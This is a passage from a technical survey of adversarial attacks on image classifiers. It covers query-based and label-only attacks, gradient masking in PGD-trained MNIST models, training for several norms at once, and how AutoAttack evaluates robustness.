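Gradient-based attacks were enough to defeat some defences in the study. Liao and colleagues trained a network to remove perturbations before classification, and their defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet under a transfer attack. The whole system was differentiable, so ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gradients were also enough against the resizing defence of Xie and colleagues. The original tests overstated robustness partly because they relied on transfer attacks, whether or not the defences' gradients were misleading.

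By contrast, SPSA was weaker than PGD against adversarial training. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of 1,000 images (0.2%), so running both attacks would have lowered accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%. With a sample of this size, the true share of such images could be as high as about 0.7%.

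Uesato and colleagues also found that the two attacks reached similar final margins on almost every image. They call this evidence "far from conclusive", but they think it adds to earlier findings that PGD reaches similar losses from different random starts and comes close to the worst possible perturbation on small networks.

The caution is justified, because SPSA was the weaker attack here. The same figures imply that SPSA failed on about 42 images (4.2%) where PGD succeeded. The two attacks are also similar, since both descend the same margin from random starting points and SPSA's queries stay within 0.01 of the current point. The experiment is good evidence against the fine-grained roughness that Uesato and colleagues set out to detect, where the loss oscillates so quickly that its exact gradient is useless, but it is much weaker evidence against wide plateaus.

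### Searching the corners of the perturbation set

An attacker can also search for a good perturbation without estimating a gradient. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, turned the problem into a choice between two values for each pixel. If the loss is roughly linear within an ℓ∞ limit, it is highest at a corner of the perturbation set, where every pixel value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. The attacker then only has to choose the set S of values to raise. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) gives the objective as

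maximise F(S) = L( x + ε Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ − ε Σ_{i∉S} eᵢ )

The region of allowed perturbations around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to try. The attack uses local search, which changes the set step by step and keeps changes that raise the loss. This method works well when F is submodular, meaning that adding an element to a set never increases F by more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. A neural network's loss need not have this property. To save queries, the attack starts by changing large blocks of the image and later divides them into smaller ones.

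SignHunter follows a similar plan. It flips the signs of large blocks, keeps the flips that help, and moves on to smaller blocks. The SignHunter paper describes this as estimating the sign of each gradient entry, so the method has something in common with both NES and combinatorial search.

Square Attack drops the fixed grid of blocks. Its ℓ∞ version, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed, works as follows:

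1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, add either +ε or −ε at random, and clip the result to valid pixel values.
2. Choose the side length of a square from a fixed schedule that starts with large squares and ends with small ones.
3. Place the square at random and choose a random sign for each colour channel.
4. Add 2ε with that sign to every pixel in the square, then project back into the perturbation set. Each pixel in the square is now ε above or ε below its original value, unless that would take it outside the valid range.
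5. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

For example, suppose a pixel started at 0.5 and is now at 0.2, with ε = 0.3. If the sign is positive, the attack moves it to 0.8. If the sign is negative, the step would move it to −0.4, so projection returns it to 0.2. Each step uses one query, whereas SPSA used 16,384.

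The schedule sets the share p of the image that each square covers. When the attack is allowed 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a 28-by-28 MNIST image with p starting at 0.8, the squares shrink from 25 pixels wide to 2.

The square shape matters because many image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, which examine small square windows of the image. A solid square contains more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an undefended ResNet-50. The attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares with one sign per colour channel, and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. Starting from uniformly random values instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91.

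The Square Attack paper also proves that a version of the search converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof assumes a smooth loss, no perturbation limit and squares whose pixels have independent signs, so it does not apply to the attack the paper recommends. Even if it did, it would offer little reassurance about a masked model, because the gradient on a plateau is already zero. On such a model, Square Attack has a practical advantage over using a gradient because it makes longer jumps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, it can move a pixel by up to 0.6 at once and so cross plateaus that SPSA's small steps would not.

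The table shows how many queries four attacks needed against an undefended ImageNet network, Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Bandits estimates gradients and saves queries by assuming that they are similar from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels. The averages and medians include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Images it failed to fool | Average queries | Median queries |
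|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Moon and colleagues' combinatorial search | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

### Query attacks on the public challenge networks

PGD-trained networks are much harder to fool, and attackers have used far more queries against them. The table compares query attacks on the two challenge networks with PGD runs and gives each attack's maximum budget per image. A gradient takes somewhat more computation than a query because it needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward pass.

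| Network | Attack | Largest budget per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, 50 starts | 5,000 gradients | 89.62% |
| MNIST | PGD, well tuned | 1.8 million gradients | 88.21% |
| MNIST | Square Attack, 50 runs | 1 million queries | 88.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, one run | 20 gradients | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 starts | 200 gradients | 45.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | SignHunter | 5,000 queries | 47.16% |

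On MNIST, Square Attack lowered the network's accuracy 1.37 percentage points further than PGD from 50 starts, so accuracy under that PGD attack overestimates the network's robustness by at least that much. The network's gradients were still useful, since tuned PGD matched Square Attack with a budget of the same order of magnitude. When Andriushchenko and colleagues published their result, the best white-box attack had reduced accuracy to 88.13%, leaving only 12 fewer correctly classified images than Square Attack.

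Square Attack was more successful on an MNIST network trained with TRADES, lowering accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best previous white-box attack. Croce and Hein later found that it outperformed the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models they tested. This suggests that following gradients is somewhat less reliable than direct search on robust MNIST models, even in the norm used in training, though the gap on both networks was small.

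On CIFAR-10, ten PGD runs lowered accuracy by almost two points more than SignHunter did, so SignHunter's result there gives no such sign of masking. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable, because SignHunter was also much weaker than Square Attack on MNIST.

### Black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models

Most tests of black-box attacks on ImageNet have used undefended networks, but Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (*RobustBlack*, 2024) ran 14 attacks against nine robust classifiers from RobustBench, using 5,000 test images and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Ten of the attacks were transfer attacks, including LGV, which builds its substitute models by training an existing network for a few more epochs and saving the weights as it trains.

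Two other attacks combine substitute networks with queries to the target. BASES attacks ten substitutes together and adjusts the weight it gives each one according to the target's responses. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations that fool four substitutes, then uses NES to search that network's inputs for a perturbation that fools the target. Square Attack used no substitute and had 1,000 queries per image.

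The table gives success rates, meaning the share of images whose predicted class changed. AutoAttack, which has access to the gradients, provides the comparison.

| Target network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 2.58% |
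| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76% | – | 1.54% | 1.55% | 1.53% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.34% | 1.38% | 0.92% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.14% | 0.96% | 0.91% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 1.03% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.47% | 1.16% | 1.07% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 25.48% | – | 2.94% | 4.77% | 2.57% |

The first three networks had standard adversarial training, which alone stopped most of the black-box attacks. On a ResNet-50, it cut TREMBA's success rate from 89.56% of images to 3.56%, and that of BASES from 81.08% to 2.83%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an effective baseline defence for systems that outsiders can only query, and that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against black-box attacks.

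The system in the last row, which combines a robust network with an ordinarily trained one, is a partial exception. It resisted AutoAttack best, but BASES fooled the system almost four times as often as it fooled Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinarily trained network makes the system vulnerable to perturbations computed on ordinarily trained substitutes.

None of the black-box attacks in the table came close to AutoAttack's success rate, so they give no evidence of gradient masking in these models. But they were a weak test for it. Where the table gives both figures, Square Attack's success rate was only 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's. It used 1,000 queries, a twentieth of the number used in a single run on the MNIST challenge network, even though a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image has 192 times as many values to change as an MNIST image.

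Djilani and colleagues tried to rule out too little computation as the reason for the low success rates of TREMBA and BASES by quadrupling both attacks' budgets against the ResNet-50. TREMBA's success rate rose from 3.56% to 5.24%, while BASES's fell slightly to 2.56%. The extra budget for BASES went into more steps on the substitutes, not more queries to the target. The test left out Square Attack, which had been the most successful black-box attack.

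At a larger limit of 16/255, doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success rate on the ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.78%. Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible, which describes BASES, whose rate rose by 0.29 points, better than it describes TREMBA.

The choice of substitute affected the success rate more than the budget did. The attacks in the table used ordinarily trained substitutes. When BASES used robust substitutes instead, its success rate rose from 2.36% to 11.95% on ResNet-18 and from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L, where it exceeded Square Attack's. Part of the gain on Swin-L may come from its similarity to one of the robust substitutes, Swin-B, which the same team had trained in the same way.

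Robust substitutes made the attacks less effective against undefended targets. The success rate of BASES on an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 81.08% to 17.94%. Consistent with this, the gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones. *BlackboxBench* (2025), which compared 59 black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also found that perturbations transfer better when the substitute and the target are trained similarly.

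LGV barely improved with a robust substitute, going from 2.17% to 2.78% on ResNet-18, because the extra training it uses to build its substitutes destroyed their robustness. All ten LGV substitutes that Djilani and colleagues tested had 0% robust accuracy. Another attack, GHOST, derived ten substitutes from the same network without retraining, and their robust accuracy averaged 51.54%.

### What a failed query attack can show

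A query attack may fail because the search was too short. One can check by counting how many known adversarial examples the attack finds. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Uesato and colleagues, SPSA succeeded on roughly nine-tenths of the images on which PGD fooled the classifier. If SPSA also found about nine-tenths of the adversarial examples that PGD missed, the two images on which only SPSA succeeded would be nearly all of them. Its share is probably lower, because an image that resists one attack tends to resist others. On the larger ImageNet models, Square Attack succeeded about a third as often as AutoAttack, so it could have missed most of any hidden adversarial examples.

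The theory gives no practical query budget after which a failure becomes conclusive. Javeri and colleagues derive a bound for attacks that estimate gradients. For a model without their defence, it limits the average squared size of the smoothed margin's gradient over T steps to

√( 4d³L⁵R / ε′T )

Here L limits how fast the margin can change, R is the perturbation limit, and ε′ is a small constant that controls the smoothing. To keep the bound the same when the number of pixel values d doubles, the attacker needs eight times as many steps. Going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would take more than 100,000 times as many. Real attacks do far better than this worst case. For example, Square Attack averaged under 200 queries on an undefended network. Even if the gradient became small, that would not prove that the attacker had found the worst perturbation.

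A query attack can also fail because the scores are misleading. Javeri and colleagues designed a defence that deliberately alters the probabilities the classifier returns, within a fixed limit, without changing the classifier itself. The margin an attacker sees then slopes in a different direction from the real one. If a perturbation lowered the real margin from 0.30 to 0.25 while the reported margin rose to 0.33, Square Attack would discard the perturbation even though it brought the attack closer to success.

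A defence that changes the class scores but never the top class reportedly makes several query attacks much less successful without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Because the top class stays the same, every adversarial example for the original model still works on the defended one, and the true robust accuracy is unchanged. The improvement under attack comes entirely from obscuring the scores. An attacker who used only the predicted label would get the same answers with or without the defence.

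## Label-only attacks and the MNIST model that failed in other norms

Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, start from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against PGD attacks under an ℓ∞ limit. On that model, label-only attacks found many adversarial examples in other norms that PGD had missed.

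### Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, looks for the misclassified image with the smallest ℓ2 distance from the original:

1. Give every pixel a random value, and draw again until the model misclassifies the result. For a targeted attack, start from any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the image stays exactly as far from the original as before.
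3. If the model still misclassifies the image, take a small step straight towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model misclassifies it, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

The attack uses the labels to set its step sizes. If the boundary between the two labels is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its sideways steps.

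On undefended networks this random walk came close to the best gradient-based attacks. Its median squared change per pixel on MNIST was 0.0036, against 0.0022 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and on CIFAR-10 it did slightly better than theirs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* also notes that many robust training methods leave a sharp-edged plateau in the loss around each image, which would mislead attacks that use gradients or estimate them from class scores.

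### Pointwise Attack

*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise Attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible. The attack turns random pixels black or white until the model misclassifies the image. Then it goes through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each to its original value if the image stays misclassified. It stops when it can't restore any more pixels.

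Suppose the noise changed pixels A, B and C, and the model errs only if A and at least one of the other two have changed. Restoring A would correct the label, so the attack leaves A changed. It can restore B, but then restoring C would also correct the label, so it ends with two changed pixels, A and C. It would miss a fourth pixel that could fool the model by itself, because the noise didn't change that pixel. Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per image in their ℓ0 tests, which makes such misses less likely.

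### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used every label to estimate a direction:

1. Blend the original image with random noise until the model misclassifies it.
2. Search along the straight line between this image and the original, halving the interval each time, to find a point x just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
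3. Draw B random directions u of length 1 and query the model at x + δu for each, where δ is tiny. Let φ be +1 if the model misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't.
4. Estimate the direction that leads most directly away from the correct label:

   ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ ( φ(x + δu) − φ̄ ) u

   where φ̄ is the average of the φ values.
5. Step in that direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified, and return to step 2.

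If the boundary is vertical and the misclassified side is on the right, directions pointing right are kept and directions pointing left are reversed, so they all point right. Their upward and downward parts cancel in the average, which therefore points straight across the boundary. For ℓ∞ attacks, HopSkipJump steps along the sign of the estimate, as PGD does with the true gradient.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. The advantage shrank with more queries, and on an MNIST network both attacks reached about 1.5 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues also tried HopSkipJump on an MNIST network with defensive distillation, which is known to mask gradients. With 50,000 queries per image, the attack fooled the network on 99% of images within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3.

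Chen and colleagues prove that, with two classes and a smooth boundary, a version of the search that uses exact gradients converges to a point where the line back to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. Another part of the boundary may be closer to the original. Later work has mainly tried to use fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares two directions by finding a distance at which one fools the model and the other does not, so it does not need to locate the boundary exactly.

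### How the MNIST model fared in three norms

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, but also attacked it with ℓ2 PGD. They reported that it kept "quite good accuracy" even when perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of 4.5, large enough to confuse a person.

Robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to a length of 0.3, because an ℓ2 change of that length can't move any pixel by more than 0.3.

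Schott and colleagues tested the trained model that Mądry and colleagues released, along with an undefended convolutional network. They ran gradient-based, score-based, transfer and label-only attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation from any attack for each image. The median size of these perturbations is the limit at which accuracy falls to 50%. They also reported accuracy at one fixed limit per norm.

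| Norm and fixed limit | Median size, undefended | Median size, PGD-trained | Accuracy at limit, undefended | Accuracy at limit, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 8% | 35% |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 9 | 4 | 19% | 0% |

PGD training quadrupled the median ℓ∞ perturbation but increased the median ℓ2 perturbation only from 1.1 to 1.4, about the ℓ2 size of turning two black pixels white. In ℓ0, the PGD-trained model was easier to fool than the undefended one. From Mądry and colleagues' own plots, Schott and colleagues estimated a median ℓ2 perturbation of more than 5.

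The difference came from the choice of attack. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5.

| Attack | What it uses | Undefended | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | gradients | 13% | 88% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | class scores | 37% | 88% |
| Transfer attacks | substitute's gradients | 14% | 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | labels | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 21% | 37% |
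| All attacks combined | – | 8% | 35% |

PGD was stronger than both label-only attacks on the undefended network but weaker than both on the PGD-trained one, even though label-only attacks receive less information. Schott and colleagues also tried estimating gradients from score differences with several step sizes, but the resulting attacks were still weaker than the label-only attacks on the PGD-trained network.

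### Gradient and label-only attacks compared

Sharma and Chen had attacked the same model with ℓ1-based adversarial examples in 2017. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, cite that attack and the study by Schott and colleagues as evidence that a defence designed for one type of perturbation offers no guarantee against others.

Tramèr and Boneh then trained their own MNIST networks, using the same design as Mądry and colleagues, and tested each on 1,000 images. For ℓ1 they needed a better gradient attack, because the standard PGD step in that norm changes only one pixel at a time. Their attack, SLIDE, changes all the pixels with the largest gradients by equal amounts, then projects the result back into the ℓ1 limit. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly with limits of 10 in ℓ1, 2 in ℓ2 and 0.3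 in ℓ∞.

| Training perturbations | SLIDE, ℓ1 | Pointwise, ℓ1 | PGD, ℓ2 | Boundary, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 72.1 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 66.9 | 15.0 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 91.1 |
| ℓ1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 70.4 | 89.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 0.4 |
| Worst of the three for each image | 72.1 | 69.6 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 71.7 |

Under ℓ2 PGD, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy, more than the 74.7% of the network trained on ℓ2 perturbations. When Tramèr and Boneh combined all their ℓ2 attacks, accuracy fell to 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 71.8% for the ℓ2-trained one. ℓ2 PGD therefore overestimated the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy on ℓ2 perturbations by at least 66.8 points.

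### The threshold filters behind the masking

Mądry and colleagues had already described the likely cause. When they inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST networks, they found that only three of its 32 filters mattered, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

ReLU(αx − β)

for a pixel x and constants α and β. Its output is zero until the pixel reaches the threshold β/α and rises steadily after that.

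Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, and consider the blank background of a digit, where every pixel is 0:

- **An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3** lets the attacker raise every background pixel to 0.3. None reaches 0.5, so the filter's output stays at zero whatever the attacker does.
- **An ℓ2 limit of 2** lets the attacker raise 11 pixels to 0.6, since 0.6 × √11 = 1.99. Each then produces an output of 0.1, which the later layers can mistake for part of a digit.
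- **The gradient** through the filter is zero for every background pixel until it crosses 0.5, so it doesn't show PGD which 11 pixels to raise.
- **A random start** of length 2 spreads over all 784 pixels and moves each by only about 2/28, or 0.07. Restarting PGD therefore hardly helps.

In one of the actual networks, Tramèr and Boneh found two filters with thresholds of about 0.3 and one with a threshold of about 0.7. Even with the lower threshold, only about one random start in a hundred would raise a single background pixel above it. The remaining filters had very small weights, so the gradient was not exactly zero, but it showed little about what would happen beyond the threshold.

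Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images and found sharp steps, with the successful gradient-free perturbation at right angles to the one PGD had found. Li and colleagues, whose second-order attack had cut a similar network's ℓ2 accuracy to 0.0%, had blamed small gradients, but Tramèr and Boneh rejected that explanation. The thresholds explain why PGD still works well on these networks in ℓ∞, which small gradients do not. Within the ℓ∞ limit, hardly any pixel crosses a threshold, so PGD climbs a loss surface that is flat but smooth.

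On a plateau like this one, curvature guides an attack no better than the gradient does, and score differences help only if they are measured over a step wide enough to cross the threshold. Label-only attacks have an advantage because they start on the other side of the threshold. In an image of uniform random noise, about 70% of pixels are already above 0.3, and the attack only has to find which of them it can lower. The Pointwise Attack restores a pixel to its original value in one jump, so the plateau does not affect it.

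### What the failure means for the model's robustness claims

Schott and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh call this verdict somewhat unfair, because the model resists ℓ∞ perturbations, as Mądry and colleagues trained it to do. The successful ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks used perturbations outside the set allowed in training, so under the rule Carlini and colleagues proposed, they do not disprove a claim of ℓ∞ robustness.

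But Mądry and colleagues also wrongly claimed that their MNIST model had significant ℓ2 resistance. With perturbations of ℓ2 length 1.5, PGD left the model with 88% accuracy, but its true accuracy under such perturbations was at most 35%.

Both criticisms are correct. The model's true ℓ2 accuracy is low because nobody trained it to resist ℓ2 perturbations, but its measured accuracy was high because the thresholds masked the gradient. Without that masking, PGD would have revealed the low accuracy in 2017, and the model would have been an ordinary example of robustness in one norm not carrying over to another.

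Changing the perturbation set doesn't affect the ℓ∞ result. Gradient masking is more worrying, since if PGD missed adversarial examples in one norm, it might also miss them in another. The model's filters give some reassurance. Their flat region only hides adversarial examples from PGD in ℓ2, but it is a real defence in ℓ∞, where the attacker can't change a background pixel enough to cross the threshold.

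Gradient-free tests in ℓ∞ mostly support this. In the study by Schott and colleagues, PGD left 90% accuracy at a limit of 0.3, and all their ℓ∞ attacks together left 88%. Using HopSkipJump with 50,000 queries, Chen and colleagues fooled the model on 11.0% of images, compared with 7.4% for PGD. HopSkipJump left an accuracy of 87.58%, slightly below the lowest figure on the public leaderboard, 88.00%. If Chen and colleagues used 1,000 images, as in their other MNIST experiments, sampling error alone could explain the difference.

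Tramèr and Boneh's own label-only test in ℓ∞ gives much weaker support. An early version of HopSkipJump left their ℓ∞-trained network with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 91.1% under PGD. But it also left their ℓ2-trained network with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under PGD. Because HopSkipJump missed most of the adversarial examples that PGD found for the ℓ2-trained network, its weak result on the ℓ∞-trained network doesn't rule out adversarial examples that PGD also missed.

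The model's ℓ∞ robustness is real but narrow. Its accuracy falls from 88% at the training limit of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Schott and colleagues also tested an ordinary network that rounded each pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Its accuracy was also 50% at 0.34, but only 64% at 0.3. Thresholding therefore explains much of the robustness on MNIST, but PGD training added to it. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled that network on every test image.

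### Evidence from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same masking on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 and attacked it in ℓ1 with a limit of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.0%. SLIDE lowered this to 19.4%, and EAD, another gradient-based attack, lowered it to 17.6%. The Pointwise Attack lowered it only to 52.7%.

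The Pointwise result alone is weak evidence, because that attack also left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 29.6% accuracy, while gradient attacks left almost none. The low accuracy under the gradient attacks is more informative. All three attacks together left 16.4% accuracy, so undiscovered adversarial examples could lower it by at most that much. On MNIST, the Pointwise Attack had exposed a gap of more than 50 points in the same norm. The CIFAR-10 network failed just as badly outside its training norm, but gradient-based attacks revealed the failure.

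Li and colleagues did not see the MNIST failure on CIFAR-10 either, probably because the images are different. Pixels in colour photographs take values across the whole range, so wherever a network places a threshold, a small change can push some pixels across it. Thresholding would also discard detail that the network needs to tell the classes apart.

The ImageNet evidence is inconclusive. Tramèr and Boneh cite Kang and colleagues (2019), who found that ImageNet models trained on one type of perturbation were not robust to others, but this finding does not show whether masking played a part. Djilani and colleagues ran black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models only within ℓ∞, so those attacks could not reveal a failure in other norms like the one on MNIST.

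### Training for several norms at once

One remedy is to train on perturbations in every relevant norm. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, one that trained on all the perturbations of each image and one that trained on only the most damaging. Both multiply the computation needed for the attack step by the number of perturbation types.

They first proved that a classifier sometimes cannot be robust in two norms at once. In their example, an input has one strong feature, which usually equals its label (+1 or −1), and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. The sum of the weak features also reveals the label. An attacker with a small ℓ1 limit can reverse the strong feature, and an attacker with a small ℓ∞ limit can make every weak feature lean the other way.

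The ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features of an input with label +1, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input with label −1. Both inputs then have a strong feature that usually points to +1 and weak features that lean towards −1. They follow the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, so they average at most 50%, which is no better than guessing. Real images are more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh present the proof as a reason to expect a trade-off, not as evidence that one is unavoidable in practice.

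They did find one in their experiments. The table shows accuracy against an attacker who can choose the most effective norm for each image. The last column gives the accuracy a single network could reach if it matched the best single-norm network in every norm and its errors overlapped as much as possible.

| Dataset and norms | Training on all perturbations | Training on the worst one | Possible without a trade-off |
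|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

On MNIST, part of the loss of accuracy came from gradient masking within the training norms. The network trained on the worst perturbation kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but only 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh combined all their ℓ2 attacks. Its training had included ℓ2 perturbations from 100 steps of PGD, so using many steps did not prevent the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described for single-step training.

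Training on ℓ2 alone did not produce threshold filters, even though they would have given a lower training loss. A plausible reason is that training on ℓ∞ examples favors thresholds because they actually block ℓ∞ perturbations. Once the network has them, ℓ2 PGD becomes less effective, and training no longer does much to make the network resist ℓ2 perturbations.

Schott and colleagues instead trained a separate generative model for each digit and chose the digit whose model best fit the image. This classifier kept 80% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 but only 8% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. A version that first rounded pixels to black or white kept 39% in ℓ2 and 77% in ℓ∞ at the same limits.

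An attacker can also combine types of perturbation in a single image. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on ℓ∞ noise as well as small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to pick one type per image, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

All of these figures come from early attempts in 2018 and 2019, and later methods may do better. Tramèr and Boneh suggested two ways to prevent masking on MNIST: training on gradient-free attacks, or extending certified defences to several norms. They expected both to require a lot of computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests of defended models, HopSkipJump used up to 50,000 queries per image, whereas PGD training on MNIST needs only 40 gradients per image at each update.

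## Adversarial training variants whose reported robustness fell

Most of the MNIST failures involved norms not used in training, but several methods that modify PGD training failed against the kind of perturbations they were trained to resist. Their reported robust accuracy was higher than that of plain PGD training, but later attacks found many more adversarial examples within the same perturbation limit. Nearly all of those attacks followed gradients, as PGD does, but used a different loss, more steps or larger steps.

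Many of the corrected figures come from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it because they blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence.

### The parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses the same settings for every deterministic model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
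- FAB also takes 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image that is still classified correctly after the whole test has therefore been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

Each Auto-PGD update adds three-quarters of an ordinary PGD step to a quarter of the previous move. The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either condition holds:

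1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must do so.
2. The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has not found a higher loss since.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. It explores the perturbation set with large steps early on, then refines the result with smaller ones.

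Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD outperformed the best of the six on 32 models. But the loss mattered more than the step rule. For the fixed-step version that was most often the best, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42%. Switching to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered it only to 54.00%.

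### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here y is the correct class, and π₁ and π₃ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. The loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same.

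Suppose three classes have logits 5, 0 and −5, the first class is correct, and a perturbation raises the second logit to 1. The table gives both losses before and after the perturbation, first with these logits and then with all of them multiplied by 22.

| Logits | Cross-entropy in 32-bit arithmetic | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, −5 | 0.0068 | −0.5 |
| 5, 1, −5 | 0.018 | −0.4 |
| 110, 0, −110 | 0 | −0.5 |
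| 110, 22, −110 | 0 | −0.4 |

At the larger scale, cross-entropy is zero before and after the perturbation, so it gives PGD no direction to follow. The DLR loss rises by 0.1 at both scales.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Under Auto-PGD, its accuracy was 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so this problem had not inflated their result.

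Auto-PGD was more effective with cross-entropy than with DLR on each of nine randomised defences. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label has changed, which helps when the model's randomness could change the prediction back.

### Plain PGD training compared with its variants

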